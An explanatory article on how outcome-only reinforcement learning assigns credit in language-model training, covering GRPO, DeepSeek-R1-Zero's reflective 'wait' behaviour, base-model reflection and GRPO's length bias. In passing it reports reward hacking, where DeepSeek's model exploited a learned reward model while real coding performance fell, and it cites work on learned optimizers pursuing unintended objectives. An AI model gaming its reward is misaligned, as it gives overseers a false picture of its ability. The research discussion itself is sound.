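# Outcome-only rewards in reinforcement learning and the emergence of search in chain-of-thought reasoning

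## How outcome-only training assigns credit

In outcome-only reinforcement learning, a program checks a language model's final answer to a problem and ignores the reasoning that led to it. Only correct answers earn a reward, and training makes the text of rewarded answers more probable. The method became a standard stage in building models for mathematics and programming during 2025. Models trained this way write long passages of reasoning before they answer, where they often check a result, give up an approach and try another. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in a year-end review, quoted by Willison (2025), that models develop such strategies "spontaneously".

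The reward is a single number for the whole answer, and every token in the answer receives the same share of it. It is harder than it looks to tell whether such a crude reward contributed to the checking and retrying. That depends on what training does to the model, token by token.

### Tokens, rollouts and the verifier

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, and the next token is drawn at random using these probabilities. This repeats until an end marker is drawn or the answer reaches a length limit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it tries. The text so far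 is the state, the next token is the action, the full answer is the episode, and the model is the policy, the rule that picks actions.

A base model has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. The text supplies the right token at every position, so every token provides a training signal. Reinforcement learning provides far less signal. The model writes a complete answer, including its reasoning (a rollout), and may generate tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward, as Dwarkesh points out in *bits per sample*. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives an average of about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

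A program called the verifier issues the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, describes the two usual kinds of verifier, which are a rule that compares a mathematical answer with the known one and a set of test cases for computer code. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, rewrites its mathematics problems so that every answer is an integer, because rules that parse fractions and roots make mistakes. For example, it changes a problem with the answer (a + √b)/c into one that asks for a + b + c.

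This kind of reward is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made an early comparison of the two, and their set-up shows why process rewards cost more. No program could check the intermediate steps, so human annotators looked for the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The team then used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores steps automatically. DeepSeek used neither outcome nor process reward models for its reasoning tasks, arguing that a model trained against them for a long time finds ways to score well without reasoning well.

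### From a reward to an update

Outcome-only training must turn a single reward, given at the end of an answer, into a change in the probability of each token. The credit assignment problem is to determine how much each token or step contributed to the result.

The basic recipe, the policy gradient, aims to raise the average reward over rollouts. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive it from that aim. Differentiating the average directly would require a sum over every possible answer. An identity from calculus turns the derivative into an average over answers the model actually samples:

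$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, J the average reward, R the reward of one rollout, x the question, and π the probability of token y at position t given what precedes it. Training samples an answer, finds the parameter change that would make each token more probable, and applies all those changes in proportion to the reward. R is outside the sum, so the same number multiplies every token's change. Shen and colleagues call this uniform credit, which each action gets regardless of what it contributed.

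Raw rewards make a poor multiplier. With rewards of 1 and 0, wrong answers change nothing at all, and a right answer to an easy question counts for as much as a right answer to a hard one. Practical algorithms therefore use the advantage, the amount by which a result beat expectation. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older of the two common algorithms, takes its expectation from a critic, a second model that estimates partway through an answer how well it will end. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the critic. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares them with one another:

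$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

G is the number of rollouts in the group, r is the reward of each rollout, and "std" is the standard deviation of those rewards. Every token of rollout i receives the same advantage. The full algorithm also limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. It divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so each token in a longer rollout gets less weight, but tokens within the same rollout are still weighted equally.

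### One group of eight

Suppose we ask a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5. The answer is 60, which is the 50 multiples of 2 plus the 20 multiples of 5, minus the 10 multiples of 10 counted twice. The model samples eight rollouts, and two of them end in 60.

The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. Their standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. These advantages depend on how many of the eight rollouts are correct, not on the scale of the rewards, so they would be identical with the rewards of 1 and −1 that *DAPO* uses.

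| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each token in a correct rollout | Advantage of each token in a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success on a hard question thus carries seven times the weight of each failure beside it.

Suppose one of the six failures correctly counts the multiples of 2, 5 and 10, notes that the overlap must be subtracted, and then miscalculates 50 + 20 − 10 as 50. Every token in it gets −0.58, so the update makes the correct counts and the necessary idea of subtracting the overlap slightly less probable. If one of the two successes mentions that 100 is a perfect square, that irrelevant remark gets +1.73 like the rest of the rollout. Zhang calls this way of sharing credit a crude approximation, though one that works for shorter answers.

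Tokens with equal weight can still change by different amounts. The push on a token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gave it, so an update barely changes a token that was at 99%. The uniform weight therefore has most of its effect where the model might well have written something else.

The method learns because credit adds up over many rollouts. Suppose four of the eight rollouts test their method on a smaller range of numbers, and both correct rollouts are among those four. The four that test receive a total credit of 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.31, and the four that don't receive −2.31, so the update favours testing. It would equally favour a phrase that happened to occur in the same four rollouts, but such coincidences cancel out over enough groups. In expectation, the updates favour only what raises the chance of a correct answer.

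Outcome-only training can still leave wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues measured this as trace error, the share of solutions with the right final answer that contain at least one wrong step. On grade-school word problems, the best model they classed as final-answer training had a trace error of 12.4%, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. But annotators disagreed so much that the 12.4% could be anything from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on how many of them had to agree that a step was wrong. That model had also started from a prompt with five worked examples. When the same training started from a model first trained to imitate human-written solutions, again with a learned scorer choosing among its answers, trace error was 3.7%. Their final-answer training also only imitated rollouts that reached the right answer, whereas GRPO also makes wrong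 ones less likely.

Process rewards assign different credit to different steps, but they don't fully isolate an error. *DeepSeekMath* describes a step-by-step version of GRPO in which a process reward model scores each step, the scores are normalised across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the scores from its own step to the end. If the failed rollout above had three steps with normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −2, their tokens would get advantages of −1, −1.5 and −2. The faulty calculation gets the lowest advantage, but the sound steps before it also get negative ones because their sums include its score. In the paper's experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version outperformed the outcome-only one.

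### When a whole group agrees

The top and bottom rows of the table hold zeros because when all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group about solving the problem. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model, if the recipe includes one, still has an effect. *DAPO* reports that the share of all-correct groups rose as its model improved, leaving fewer useful questions in each batch. Its solution was to discard groups whose rewards were all the same and sample others until the batch was full. Adding this step to its other changes raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes the same filtering rule.

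The loss of signal is more serious on hard problems. *DAPO* and *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16 attempts per problem. A model that solves a given problem once in a hundred tries has about a 15% chance of producing at least one success in a group. In the other 85% of cases it gets no signal from the problem, and it never gets any from a problem it never solves. Outcome-only training can therefore reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally, and this applies to ways of reasoning as much as to answers.

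### Search in text

The other correct rollout in the group might run like this:

> There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, so the total is 70. Let me test that on 1 to 10. The method gives 5 + 2 = 7, but there are six numbers: 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10. So adding is wrong, because it counts 10 twice. Going back to the two counts, I need to subtract the 10 multiples of 10, so the total is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60.

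The passage contains a check (the trial on 1 to 10), a backtrack (the return to the two counts) and a second attempt. This is search in text, which means trying, checking, abandoning and replacing lines of reasoning within the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer). Reflection is a looser term for any text in which the model reconsiders what it has already written, often after a word such as "wait". The training program also tries alternatives when it samples eight rollouts, but no rollout can draw on another, whereas the second attempt in the passage directly uses the first one's failure.

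Under GRPO, every token of the passage gets +1.73, including the incorrect total of 70. In a rollout that stopped at 70, the same opening tokens get −0.58. An outcome reward makes no deduction for a mistake that the model later corrects, so false starts don't lower the reward unless they push the response past its length limit. Many recipes cut off overlong rollouts and penalise them, and *DAPO* warns that this can penalise sound reasoning for its length alone.

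Researchers in AI alignment, who study whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, were asking about learned search before reasoning models existed. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training produces a system that is itself an optimizer, meaning one that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Their main worry was that this objective might differ from the one the developers trained on. They argued that varied tasks favour search, because training has to optimize for every kind of case, while a system that searches can devote all its computation to the current one. They also expected that storage for intermediate results would encourage search and that a penalty on computing time would discourage it.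 A chain of thought provides such storage, and outcome-only training puts little penalty on using it. Reasoning models are therefore a natural place to look for learned search, and some of that search may be written in the chain of thought. However, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behaviour, so a model could produce text that reads like search without searching internally, or search without writing any of it down.

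### Three forms of the question

The strongest claim is that coarse credit assignment caused the search. A correct answer receives full reward regardless of how many false starts precede it, so a model can increase its reward by using tokens to check its work and try again. If the claim is right, finer credit assignment with the same base model and problems should produce less search or produce it later. One difficulty is that this argument conflates rewarding only the final answer with giving every token equal credit. PPO with a critic can do the former without the latter, and the incentive to check one's work seems to come from rewarding only the final answer.

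A weaker claim is that crude credit allowed the search, whereas finer credit would have suppressed it. A process reward might have marked the total of 70 as an error as soon as it appeared, and a model trained this way could learn to avoid tentative steps altogether. *DeepSeek-R1* proposes a related hypothesis, that reasoning patterns defined by humans limit what a model explores and that training without restrictions leaves more room for new ones. DeepSeek gave this as its reason for not first training the model to imitate worked solutions, which explains a design choice but doesn't test process rewards. The effect of finer credit also depends heavily on what it measures. A score for whether each statement is true would penalize the 70, while a score for whether each step improves the chance of finishing correctly could strongly reward the check.

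Outcome-only credit and the emergence of search may also have merely coincided. Search could have come from pretraining text full of people correcting themselves, problems that can hardly be solved without trial and error, and answers long enough to allow it, while outcome-only credit was simply what laboratories were using at the time. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic dominate current practice, so most models that search would have been trained with uniform credit whatever the true cause. An early result in *DeepSeekMath* also fits this explanation. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy when the most common of several sampled answers counted as its answer, but it did not raise the share of problems that at least one sample solved. *DeepSeekMath* interprets this to mean that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.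 However, the experiment used a learned reward model and capped answers at 1,024 tokens, which left little room for search.

A single training run in which search appears is consistent with all three of these claims. Distinguishing them requires comparisons that vary how credit is assigned while keeping the base model and problems fixed, and others that vary the base model while keeping credit assignment fixed.

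## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reflection under a final-answer reward

Much of the evidence that outcome-only training leads to search comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a precursor to DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, whereas R1 first learned from thousands of reasoning examples that people had helped to edit.

### The run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually put a base model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. DeepSeek skipped this stage to avoid limiting the model's exploration. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that human-written answers often leave out reflection and verification.

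Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, so the 10,400-step run produced about 5.3 million rollouts. It took about 198 hours on 512 processors, and DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000. The problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

Every question went into a short template that told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The template didn't mention checking, reflecting or trying alternatives.

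DeepSeek scored each rollout with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags, so the reward did not depend on the answer alone. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so once all 16 rollouts use the tags, the format reward cancels out. The advantage then depends only on the accuracy reward, which doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning.

The penalty for drifting from a reference model was also fairly loose. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model, so the model could move far from V3-Base over the run as long as it moved gradually.

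### Why DeepSeek used no reward model

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models mainly because the model being trained might exploit them, a problem known as reward hacking. It had seen this happen with its own reward model for general helpfulness, when the reward kept rising during training while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This episode shows the risk, but it doesn't test a reward model built for reasoning.

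DeepSeek describes further difficulties with process reward models. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labelling doesn't scale. DeepSeek tried process reward models and found them good at ranking finished answers, but judged their benefit during reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. In describing these attempts, DeepSeek gives no scores and doesn't mention reflection.

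DeepSeek also tried to build search into the training explicitly. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo also used, to explore answers piece by piece, guided by a learned value model. It then trained on the resulting answers. Because text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, DeepSeek capped the number of branches, but the model could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model that guided every step was also hard to train. DeepSeek adds that these failures don't prove that either approach is unworkable.

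### Scores and longer responses

R1-Zero's pass@1 score on the 2024 AIME, the average accuracy of single answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one, the score reached 86.7%.

Accuracy improved most on hard problems. On MATH, a collection of competition problems rated by difficulty from level 1 to 5, accuracy at levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. At level 5 it rose from about 55% to 90%.

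Responses grew longer as accuracy rose, although the reward had no length term. DeepSeek describes this growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". One of its own training settings makes this explanation hard to accept, as the timing of the model's use of the word "wait" will show.

### Counting reflective words

DeepSeek looked for reflection in the longer responses by counting words that signal it. Three experts each suggested words, then merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level.

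R1-Zero hardly used the word "wait" early in training and used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000. After step 8,000, its use of the word rose in large spikes. DeepSeek calls this sudden increase an "aha moment" and illustrates it with a response from an intermediate version of the model.

The question in that example asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares twice to remove the roots and arrives at x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After some lines that DeepSeek omits, it writes:

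> Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here.

The model then announces that it will re-evaluate the problem step by step, returns to the original equation and squares both sides again.

This is plainly backtracking in form, but it is less clear that it helped. The fourth-degree equation is correct and factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0. Only one root, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, satisfies the original equation, so it is the answer. Unless the omitted lines contain a mistake, the model abandoned a sound derivation that was nearly finished. Its new attempt begins with the same step, and the excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer.

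A word count can show that the text changed and roughly when, but not that the model reconsidered anything. "But" and "however" are common in reasoning that never revisits an earlier step, and some of the five- to sevenfold rise may only reflect longer responses, which have room for more of every word.

Even the word "wait" has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) locates the point in a response where the probability of the answer jumps, and sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after that point. A "wait" before the jump typically extends or revises the reasoning, while one after it introduces a re-check of an answer the model has already found.

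Models can also reason without writing "wait". *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a way to block "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words during generation. This made the reasoning more efficient and kept performance acceptable. Either much of the reflection was unnecessary, or the models kept reflecting using different words.

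In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 models, some trained by other teams and some by themselves, that were trained like DeepSeek's R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly on a base model. All 18 base models hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Yet in 17 of the 18 models, "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens, and other openers such as "hmm" and "let me check" didn't replace it.

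They also taught a small model to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with the word. The fine-tuned model wrote it 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After they trained this model with GRPO, its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word never appeared in a sample of about three million tokens. The word also nearly disappeared under a much higher length limit. Many of the fine-tuned model's responses had been hitting the original limit, which might otherwise have explained the loss.

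In the models Kou and colleagues studied, which had up to 32 billion parameters, rewarding only the final answer was not enough to make a model write "wait". R1-Zero may have behaved differently because it is much larger, or because its pretraining data included reasoning text, as DeepSeek acknowledges.

Kou and colleagues also tested whether "wait" appears more often after errors, which is more informative than counting the word. They used OLMo-3, an open model whose base version already writes "wait". They gave it partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error and recorded whether the word appeared within two sentences. Reinforcement learning raised its frequency from 47.1% to 73.7% after an error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% after correct steps. The word therefore became a better sign of an error in that model. DeepSeek's counts for R1-Zero don't separate uses after errors from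 uses after correct steps.

Using another language model to label the reflections isn't a safe substitute either. Kou and colleagues had two automated judges and human experts label the same 60 sentences. One judge's labels showed genuine revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9% during training, while the experts' labels showed a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%.

### The change in the length limit

At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. It reports that this change made both accuracy and response length jump at that step. The spikes in the use of "wait" came after step 8,000, so the "aha moment" nearly coincided with the new limit.

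The limit matters because a response that is cut off before stating an answer can't receive the accuracy reward. Before step 8,200, this would happen to a rollout that rejected its first result, started again and ran past 32,768 tokens. If other rollouts in the group succeeded, every token in this one got a negative advantage, including each "wait". Under the new limit, the same rollout could finish and receive the full reward. Training would then favour long reconsideration more strongly than before, even though it still assigned credit in the same way.

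The new limit could explain why the increase in reflective words was sudden, which is what DeepSeek's term "aha moment" refers to. It can't explain the whole increase, because the ten words had been growing gradually more common during training, and "wait" had appeared occasionally since about step 4,000. Continuing a copy of the model from step 8,200 under the old limit would have shown how much of the spike was due to the higher limit.

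A more recent and larger run has a similar weakness. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model, and they report that self-verification developed spontaneously. They too raised the length limit during training, though gradually, and they chose not to divide each rollout's contribution by its length, explicitly to encourage longer responses. The reasoning became so long and repetitive that training grew unstable, so the team went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on shortened versions of the best traces before continuing.

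### The same reward on other base models

The R1-Zero run used the same method of credit assignment throughout. DeepSeek didn't also train V3-Base with step-level rewards or a critic to see whether that would change when, or whether, reflection appeared. It compared GRPO with PPO on a smaller model, but measured accuracy rather than reflection. The R1-Zero run therefore shows only that uniform credit and search in text occurred together.

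DeepSeek first tried base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither showed meaningful improvement on AIME. Their responses grew longer but tended to be repetitive, and the extra length did not improve accuracy.

DeepSeek later applied the recipe to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, for more than 10,000 steps. It compared the result with a distilled copy of the same base model, which was trained to imitate about 800,000 examples made with R1, without reinforcement learning.

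| Base model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning only (R1-Zero) | 77.9% | 95.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |

With the same method of credit assignment, the Qwen model scored 31 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME. Distillation raised the same base model to 72.6%, so it was capable of more than it achieved when rewarded for final answers. The comparison with R1-Zero is imperfect because the Qwen run kept the limit of 32,768 tokens throughout and used only mathematics, programming and science problems.

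These scores don't measure how much either Qwen model searched. Kou and colleagues provide some evidence from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another team had trained from the same Qwen base with PPO and no fine-tuning. It scored 91.4% on MATH-500, almost the same as DeepSeek's run, and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. The version distilled from R1 wrote it 3.25 times per thousand tokens. So on this base model, the word came from imitation, and a model could do very well on MATH-500 while almost never using it.

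In its one attempt to rule out imitation, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, so the pretraining data shouldn't have contained any reasoning model's output. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek concludes that models can develop advanced reasoning strategies on their own. The result shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can benefit from this training, but again, a score doesn't show whether the model checked its work or backtracked.

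### What the search looks like in R1

The most detailed description of the search covers R1, not R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) analyses R1's reasoning traces, and edited training examples strongly influenced those traces. DeepSeek collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred examples that included reflection and verification, and it warns that R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects these choices. For instance, R1 often writes "I", while R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person.

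Marjanović and colleagues divided 400 traces into stages, using GPT-4o to label the stages and checking the labels themselves. R1 first restates the problem and what it has to find. It then breaks the problem into parts and works out a first answer, a stage they call the bloom cycle. In the reconstruction cycles that follow, which often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively", it reconsiders something from the bloom cycle and may arrive at a different answer. Finally, it expresses confidence in one answer and stops. The opening and closing stages are about the same length whatever the task, and most of the variation in trace length comes from the reconstruction cycles.

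The bloom cycle is usually the longest. Later cycles tend to get shorter, though a longer one appears about every five cycles. In the long cycles, R1 tries a new approach and follows it through. In the short ones, it either drops a new idea almost at once or returns to one it has already examined. Marjanović and colleagues call these returns rumination.

In one example, R1 must count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. R1 treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. In the next cycle it fixes Pierre's seat and gets 240, which counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. It writes that the two results conflict and continues. It gets 240 again in cycle 13, starts a formula and abandons it in cycle 18, and gets 480 from another approach in cycle 20.

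This is clearly search in text, but it is inefficient. R1 had the right answer at the start but could not reliably identify it as correct. On easy problems, the checking can add almost nothing. When asked to add two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, R1 gets three, then repeatedly re-examines what "half that much" might mean and gets three each time.

Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 traces from R1 for each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME and grouped them by length. Overall, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. Because they compared attempts at the same problem, the fall can't simply mean that harder problems need longer traces. Long traces may still be a symptom of failure, since R1 keeps writing when it hasn't found an approach that works. In other cases, R1 finds the right answer, wrongly rejects it and finishes with another.

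Searching within one response can nevertheless solve problems that repeated sampling doesn't. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, although the 16 answers together used more tokens than R1 did. DeepSeek argues that this is because separate samples can't build on one another. R1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much search contributed.

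Uniform credit may explain R1's redundant checks. When a rollout is correct, a third check of the fibre problem gets the same advantage as the addition that solved it. But DeepSeek also favoured examples with verification when selecting R1's fine-tuning data, and R1's traces alone can't show whether uniform credit or those examples made it check so often.

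## Reflection in base models, and the length bias in GRPO

R1-Zero had no worked examples to imitate, so its habit of reflecting must have come from the reward, pretraining or both. Sceptics had already noticed reflective phrases in the smaller base models that other teams used to try to replicate DeepSeek's run. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for such phrases in DeepSeek-V3-Base itself. They also found a flaw in GRPO that can lengthen responses without improving them. This matters because many researchers had taken R1-Zero's growing responses as a sign that it was learning to reflect.

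### Reflection before any reward

Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to six base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. A base model may continue a question instead of answering it, so they looked for the template that led each model to answer most often. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, which they take as a sign that it is a nearly pure base model.

Liu and colleagues searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck", "double-check" and "think again". They left out "wait", which is on DeepSeek's list, because it produced too many false positives. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to detect reflection that used none of the listed phrases. They combined the two methods so that each could filter out the other's mistakes.

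V3-Base reflects before any reinforcement learning. In a response to a problem about Pascal's triangle, it breaks off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it reaches an invalid solution and proposes checking the problem's conditions again.

Liu and colleagues' counting method makes reflection look more common than it is. They sampled eight responses to each question and counted the question if at least one response contained reflection. If each response had a 5% chance of containing reflection, about a third of the questions would count. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Kou and colleagues, who found the word "wait" almost absent from the responses of 18 smaller base models.

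But a behavior doesn't have to be common for GRPO to reinforce it. At the same 5% rate, more than half of all groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one reflective response. Training could then reinforce reflection from the first steps, if reflective responses were correct more often than the others in their group.

Reflection this early also makes the "aha moment" harder to define. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Aha Moments* that reflection alone can't be the criterion if a model reflects before RL training begins. They point to another replication in which the model learned to correct itself but never adopted the human-sounding tone of R1-Zero's "Wait, wait."

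Some of the false positives show a simple form of search in text. One response tries values in turn to find a multiple of 23 that is 4 more than a multiple of 89, writing "check again" after each failure. Another tests whether 496 is a multiple of 3, rejects it and moves on to 492. Both replace candidates that fail, but neither reconsiders its earlier reasoning, so a count of reflection should leave them out. Base models may therefore search more than such a count suggests.

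Liu and colleagues also ran R1-Zero on the 500 questions and found that it reflected more often than V3-Base, so training did increase reflection. To test whether responses with reflection were more accurate, they took the questions on which at least one of eight responses contained reflection and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

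This is weaker evidence against reflection than it may seem. R1-Zero solves most MATH problems, and reflection can add little on problems where responses are nearly always right with or without it. A model may also reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly, which would lower the accuracy of reflective responses even if reflection helps. Liu and colleagues add that reflection could still have helped the model explore during training, which their comparison doesn't measure.

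### What the pretraining data contained

*DeepSeek-R1* suggests where the reflection may have come from. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add text generated by other models. But it found that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and it accepts that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code, so DeepSeek believes the model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces. In an account close to the sceptics' own, DeepSeek credits this exposure with the model's ability to produce plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning could then identify and optimise.

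A direct test would be to pretrain the same model with and without such text, then apply the same reinforcement learning to both. Liu and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter base model from Meta. They applied reinforcement learning to three versions: the original model, one with further pretraining on mathematical text, and one with additional pretraining on mathematics questions joined to their answers. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

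| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With mathematical text and question–answer pairs | 0.1% | 20.7% |

All three runs assigned credit in the same way, yet their final scores differ by a factor of three. The last row also shows that a model's starting score can be a poor predictor of its score after reinforcement learning. The scores don't show whether pretraining also affects how much the model searches.

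Pretraining can also make the gains from reinforcement learning look larger than they are. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on the same five benchmarks when given only the question, but 26.5% with a commonly used chat template and 0.0% with DeepSeek's template. Liu and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data included questions joined directly to answers, so any template makes the input less like its training data. Reinforcement learning with the chat template raised the model's score to 51.4%. This is 25 points above its original score with that template but only 13 points above its original score without one, so almost half of the apparent improvement restored an ability that the template had disrupted.

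### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

With GRPO's division by length written out, and leaving aside the limits on the size of an update and the penalty for drift, the change to the parameters is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat A_i}{L_i}\big(g_{i,1}+g_{i,2}+\dots+g_{i,L_i}\big)$$

where L_i is the number of tokens in rollout i, and g_{i,t} is the gradient of the log-probability of its token t, the parameter change that would make that token more probable. The weight on each token is therefore the rollout's advantage divided by its length.

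Suppose a model has reached a wrong result after 1,000 tokens. It can stop there or write "wait" and continue to 4,000 tokens, but on this question it will be wrong either way. If two of the eight rollouts in the group are correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO divides this by the response's length, so each token gets −0.58/1,000 = −0.00058 in the short answer and −0.58/4,000 = −0.000145 in the long one, a quarter as much.

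The update pushes down both the token that ends the short answer and the "wait" that prolongs the longer one, but it pushes the ending down four times as hard. Because the probabilities of all next tokens must sum to one, "wait" becomes more likely and stopping less likely. Without the division, the two pushes would be equal and cancel out on average. A model trained with the division can thus learn to write "wait" after a wrong result even if doing so never leads to a correct answer.

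For correct answers, the effect is reversed. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens gets four times as much credit per token as one of 4,000, so training favours brevity and discourages redundant checks. This is why Tang and colleagues could drop the division in *Ring-Zero* to encourage longer responses, while Liu and colleagues dropped it to prevent needless length. The division's overall effect depends on whether the pressure towards shorter correct answers or longer incorrect ones is stronger in a given run.

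Implementations of PPO can have the same bias as GRPO. The formula for PPO sums over the tokens of a response without dividing by their number, but Liu and colleagues examined five open-source PPO implementations and found the division in all of them. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every training text has the same length and the division does no harm. One of the five is Open-Reasoner-Zero, so replacing GRPO with PPO in practice would not necessarily have removed the bias.

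### The second bias and Dr. GRPO

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which raises the weight of questions that are very hard or very easy for the model relative to those in between. When four of eight rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles every advantage. When one or seven are correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples them. The absolute values of the advantages for a question with one success in eight add up to 44% of the total for an evenly split question before the division, and 66% after it.

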